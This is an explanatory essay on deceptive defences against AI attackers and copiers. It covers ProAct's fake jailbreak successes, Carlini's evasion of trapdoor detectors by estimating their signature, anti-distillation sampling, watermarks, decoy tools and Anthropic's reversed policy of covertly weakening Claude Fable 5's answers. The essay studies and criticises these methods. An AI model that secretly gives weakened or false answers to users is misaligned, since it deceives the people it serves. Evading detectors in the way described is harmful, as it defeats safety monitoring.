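Programs that search for jailbreaks may be easier to fool than people. A typical one sends a prompt, has a language model judge the reply, rewrites the prompt if it failed, and stops when the judge reports success. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ProAct that exploits that last step.

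ProAct starts only after the protected model has refused a request. A second model reads a short summary of the request and writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, often meaningless text encoded in Base64 or Morse code. A third model judges whether the reply looks harmful enough, and the second model revises it until it passes or the system reaches its limit. The attacking program then records a success and stops searching.

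Zhao and colleagues tested six models against four such programs. ProAct lowered the programs' success rate by an average of 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. Results varied widely against X-Teaming, which attacks over several messages. On one set of requests, its success rate fell from 100% to 9% with GPT-OSS, while on another it fell only from 79% to 69% with Llama 3. Combining ProAct with a filter on GPT-4.1-mini's answers cut X-Teaming's success rate to 2% or less.

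The attacking programs ran with their original settings, so these results don't cover an attacker who knows about ProAct. Such an attacker could decode each reply before judging it, or set the program to continue after its first success.

Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured it on an instruction-following benchmark, whose prompts a model is unlikely to refuse. The risk is to users whose innocent requests the model would otherwise wrongly refuse. Instead of a refusal, they would receive encoded nonsense that looks like instructions for a crime.

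### Trapdoors in image classifiers

An earlier attempt put the trap inside the model itself. Image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mistake, say, one road sign for another. Attackers usually calculate these changes, adjusting the image step by step in whichever direction makes the wrong answer more likely.

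In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) proposed planting a weakness that an attacker's search would easily find. During training, the defender adds a chosen pattern to some images and labels them wrongly, so the classifier learns the pattern as a shortcut to the wrong label. The attacker's search should find this shortcut, which the researchers call a *trapdoor*, before any natural weakness.

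The defender records the network's average internal activity when the pattern is present, and this average is called the trapdoor's signature. A detector then compares each new image's activity with the signature by cosine similarity, the measure Vetterl and Clayton used to recognise honeypots, and raises an alarm if the two are too similar. Shan and colleagues detected the leading attacks of the time with high accuracy and little effect on normal images. They assumed that attackers could have full access to the classifier but not to the detector.

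Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, got early access to the code from its developers before the paper was published at a 2020 conference. His paper *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that he defeated the basic version of the defence in two and a half hours. He measured the chance that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal image, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The defence had scored at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Carlini reduced this to 0.02, so the detector nearly always rated his attacks as less suspicious than normal images.

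While an image fooled the classifier, his method changed it to look less like the trapdoor. When the image stopped fooling the classifier, the method changed it back towards the wrong answer, but only in directions that didn't make it look more like the trapdoor.

This requires the signature, which the defender keeps secret. But an attacker can estimate it, because ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor. Suppose the signature is (3, 4), and three ordinary attacks produce the activity (4, 4), (2, 3) and (3, 5). Each has a similarity of about 0.99 or more to the signature, so the detector would catch all three. Their average is:

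((4 + 2 + 3) / 3, (4 + 3 + 5) / 3) = (3, 4)

The attacker now has the signature and can search for an attack whose activity doesn't resemble it. Activity of (4, −3), for example, has a similarity of zero, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0.

Attackers can find a trapdoor because it has to attract them reliably. They can also test for it on a private copy of the classifier, where no detector is running. Secrecy protects a trap much better when each test exposes the attacker, as testing a canary key usually does.

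Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and checking more layers of the network. They called their results preliminary, and Carlini didn't test the new version. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim that trapdoors detect attacks accurately, which overstates how well the basic version works.

### Answers that teach a copier badly

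Distillation gives developers another reason to tamper with answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. New accounts replaced banned ones. Anthropic says it is developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers.

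Most published methods alter the model's reasoning, the written steps that lead to an answer, because a student model learns a lot from them. *Antidistillation sampling*, an early method, changes the odds of each next word. A small model stands in for the copier's and estimates which words would make its training go worse. The teacher, the model that the defender wants to protect, then favours those words:

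Adjusted score = teacher's score + λ × estimated harm to the student

The number λ sets the strength of the effect. If the teacher gives "so" a score of 2.0 and "hence" 1.5, it writes "so" 62% of the time, because the probability of each word is proportional to e raised to its score. If the estimated harm is 0.1 for "so" and 0.9 for "hence" and λ is 1, the scores become 2.1 and 2.4, and the teacher writes "hence" 57% of the time. A reader would hardly notice such small changes, but they add up over a million answers.

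Stronger changes also affect legitimate readers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows cases in which the final answer was right but the reasoning switched languages or broke into meaningless fragments. DOGe, a gentler method, retrains the last layer of the teacher model and preserves the model's reasoning ability. But it lowered student models' performance by only 4.38%, according to *Answer-then-Edit* (2026).

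Newer methods try to avoid this compromise. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning so that people can still follow it, and reports that student models trained on it, with up to 32 billion parameters, perform worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential passages so that someone copying the model is less likely to notice.

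A copier who does notice can clean the text before training on it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) points out that most studies assume the copier won't try. The paper's own defence changes the style of the reasoning, and a paraphrasing program from 2023 failed to undo the damage, but a company that trains large models has better tools. It can also train a small student on a sample of the answers and measure how well it learns, much as Carlini experimented on his copy of the classifier.

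### Marks that survive copying

A developer can also mark the answers while leaving them intact, so that a copy can be traced to its origin. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes one such mark. When several words would work equally well, a secret key and the preceding few words determine which one the model uses. Readers can't see the pattern, but someone with the key can check for it.

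A model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the watermark's word choices, and researchers call such watermarks *radioactive*. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports a test that detected the watermark when only 1% of the training text carried it. A model trained only on unmarked text would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing so strong a result.

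Suppose the key favours one of two words at each choice. An unrelated model would pick the favoured word 50% of the time, and a copy might do so 51% of the time. In 1,000 choices, the copy picks it about 10 times more often than expected, but chance alone produces at least that large an excess about 26% of the time. In 100,000 choices the excess is about 1,000. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation, is:

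½ × √100,000 ≈ 158

An excess of more than six standard deviations would happen by chance less than one time in a billion. A weak mark can therefore be strong evidence, but only if the developer can get a lot of text from the suspected copy.

*TextSeal* (2026) tested three watermarks, and all of them carried over to student models, so a watermark can expose a copy. It does not make the copy worse, however. The students' maths accuracy still rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, with no significant difference between marked and unmarked text.

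Earlier marks were less durable. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (Yang, Dang and Chang, 2019) found that distillation removed watermarks embedded in neural networks, because the marks were unrelated to the task the student model was learning. Text watermarks last longer because they are part of the text the student learns to imitate. Even so, the mark in *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) weakened when researchers tried to remove it, though it survived further training.

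*Radioactive Feedback* marked student models using only scores, with no text to imitate. This could matter in practice, because Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. Some tests for a mark need more access to the suspected copy than a rival would allow, but *Watermark Basins* (2026) presents one that doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Anthropic introduced Claude's watermark to comply with European law on labelling AI-generated text, and doesn't mention distillation in its explanation. The watermark is a version of SynthID, one of the three methods that *TextSeal* tested, so it may well carry over to models trained on Claude's answers. But Anthropic says the watermark is usually sparser in code, where exact wording matters, and coding was one of the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly tried to copy.

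### Strings that reveal training on a dataset

The owner of a dataset can plant a simpler mark, a long random string that appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has probably trained on the data. Suppose the owner withholds the last eight characters, each of which is one of 16 symbols. The chance of guessing them is:

1 / 16⁸ ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion

Creators of AI benchmarks use such strings mainly to help developers keep test questions out of training data. As with the canary in a system prompt, anyone who wants to hide the source can delete the string. A model may also train on the data without memorising the string, or learn the string from a web page that quotes it. A correct completion is therefore strong evidence that the model saw the string, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the data.

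*Radioactive data* (2020) marks images with slight changes, so it needs no visible string. Training on the marked images was detectable even when they made up only 1% of the data. At 2% or more, the mark also survived distillation into a second model.

### Decoy tools in Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. alex000kim (2026) found a setting in it called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When the setting is on, the program sends Anthropic's server a request to silently add fake tool definitions. Trend Micro, a security company, describes the feature as a way to stop competitors from training on recorded traffic. A model trained on such recordings might learn to call tools that don't exist.

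Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The code is good evidence that Anthropic built the feature, but it doesn't show how many customers had it switched on or whether it hindered anyone's attempt to copy the model. Fake tools could also confuse the model doing a customer's work, in this or any other deployed agent.

### When the person deceived is innocent

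A model that gives false or weakened answers to anyone its detector flags is more likely to mislead innocent people than a fake server, which few people have an innocent reason to enter. In the earlier example of slowing down suspicious accounts, the detector flagged about 11 innocent customers for every abuser. Slow answers would annoy those customers, but if the answers were false, the customers might act on them.

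Anthropic tried hidden weakening when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the original documentation, quoted by Willison (2026), the company would make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier AI, such as designing chips or building systems to train large models. It would do this by altering the user's prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its weights, and the user would see no sign of the change. Safeguards against biological misuse, hacking and distillation were visible to users.

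Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that would be 30,000. Even if nine in ten of those were flagged correctly, the other 3,000 would get deliberately weakened answers by mistake.

One argument for secrecy is that a competitor who sees a refusal can reword the request, open another account or switch to another model. Anthropic argued that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban through safeguards avoided helping those most willing to break it. ProAct's results support the idea that false success can stop an attacker, but only when the attacker is an automated program that trusts its own judge. A company building frontier models would test the code it received and might soon notice the problem. A student with no other model for comparison would be less likely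 to notice, so the deception could work best on people it wasn't meant for.

Hidden errors are also difficult to correct. When a model wrongly refuses, customers complain and the developer can use the complaints to improve its detector, but customers won't complain about a safeguard they can't see. People who know the safeguard exists may also blame it for ordinary mistakes, just as some participants in the Tularosa study thought they saw deception on a network that had none.

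Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear that it isn't doing so. One stated reason, quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly broke this commitment, even though Anthropic applied it from outside the model. The same technique could make a model less honest with one political party or one person, and governments could press companies to use it that way. Forethought wants companies to promise not to make such hidden changes, and to apply their published rules to the whole system as well as the model.

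The policy drew fierce criticism. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such work but calls the hidden method a serious mistake.

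Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours. The revised *System Card* (2026) says that flagged requests now go to an older Opus model, and users can see when this happens. Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false alarms while the company improved the detector, but customers can now recognise a false alarm and report it or use another product.

Open refusal gives attackers more information, but a developer can still keep some things secret. The constitution doesn't require Claude to explain why it declines a request, so Anthropic can conceal how its detector works without giving anyone a false answer. Anthropic can also watermark every answer, which helps trace copies and doesn't require deciding which customers are honest.
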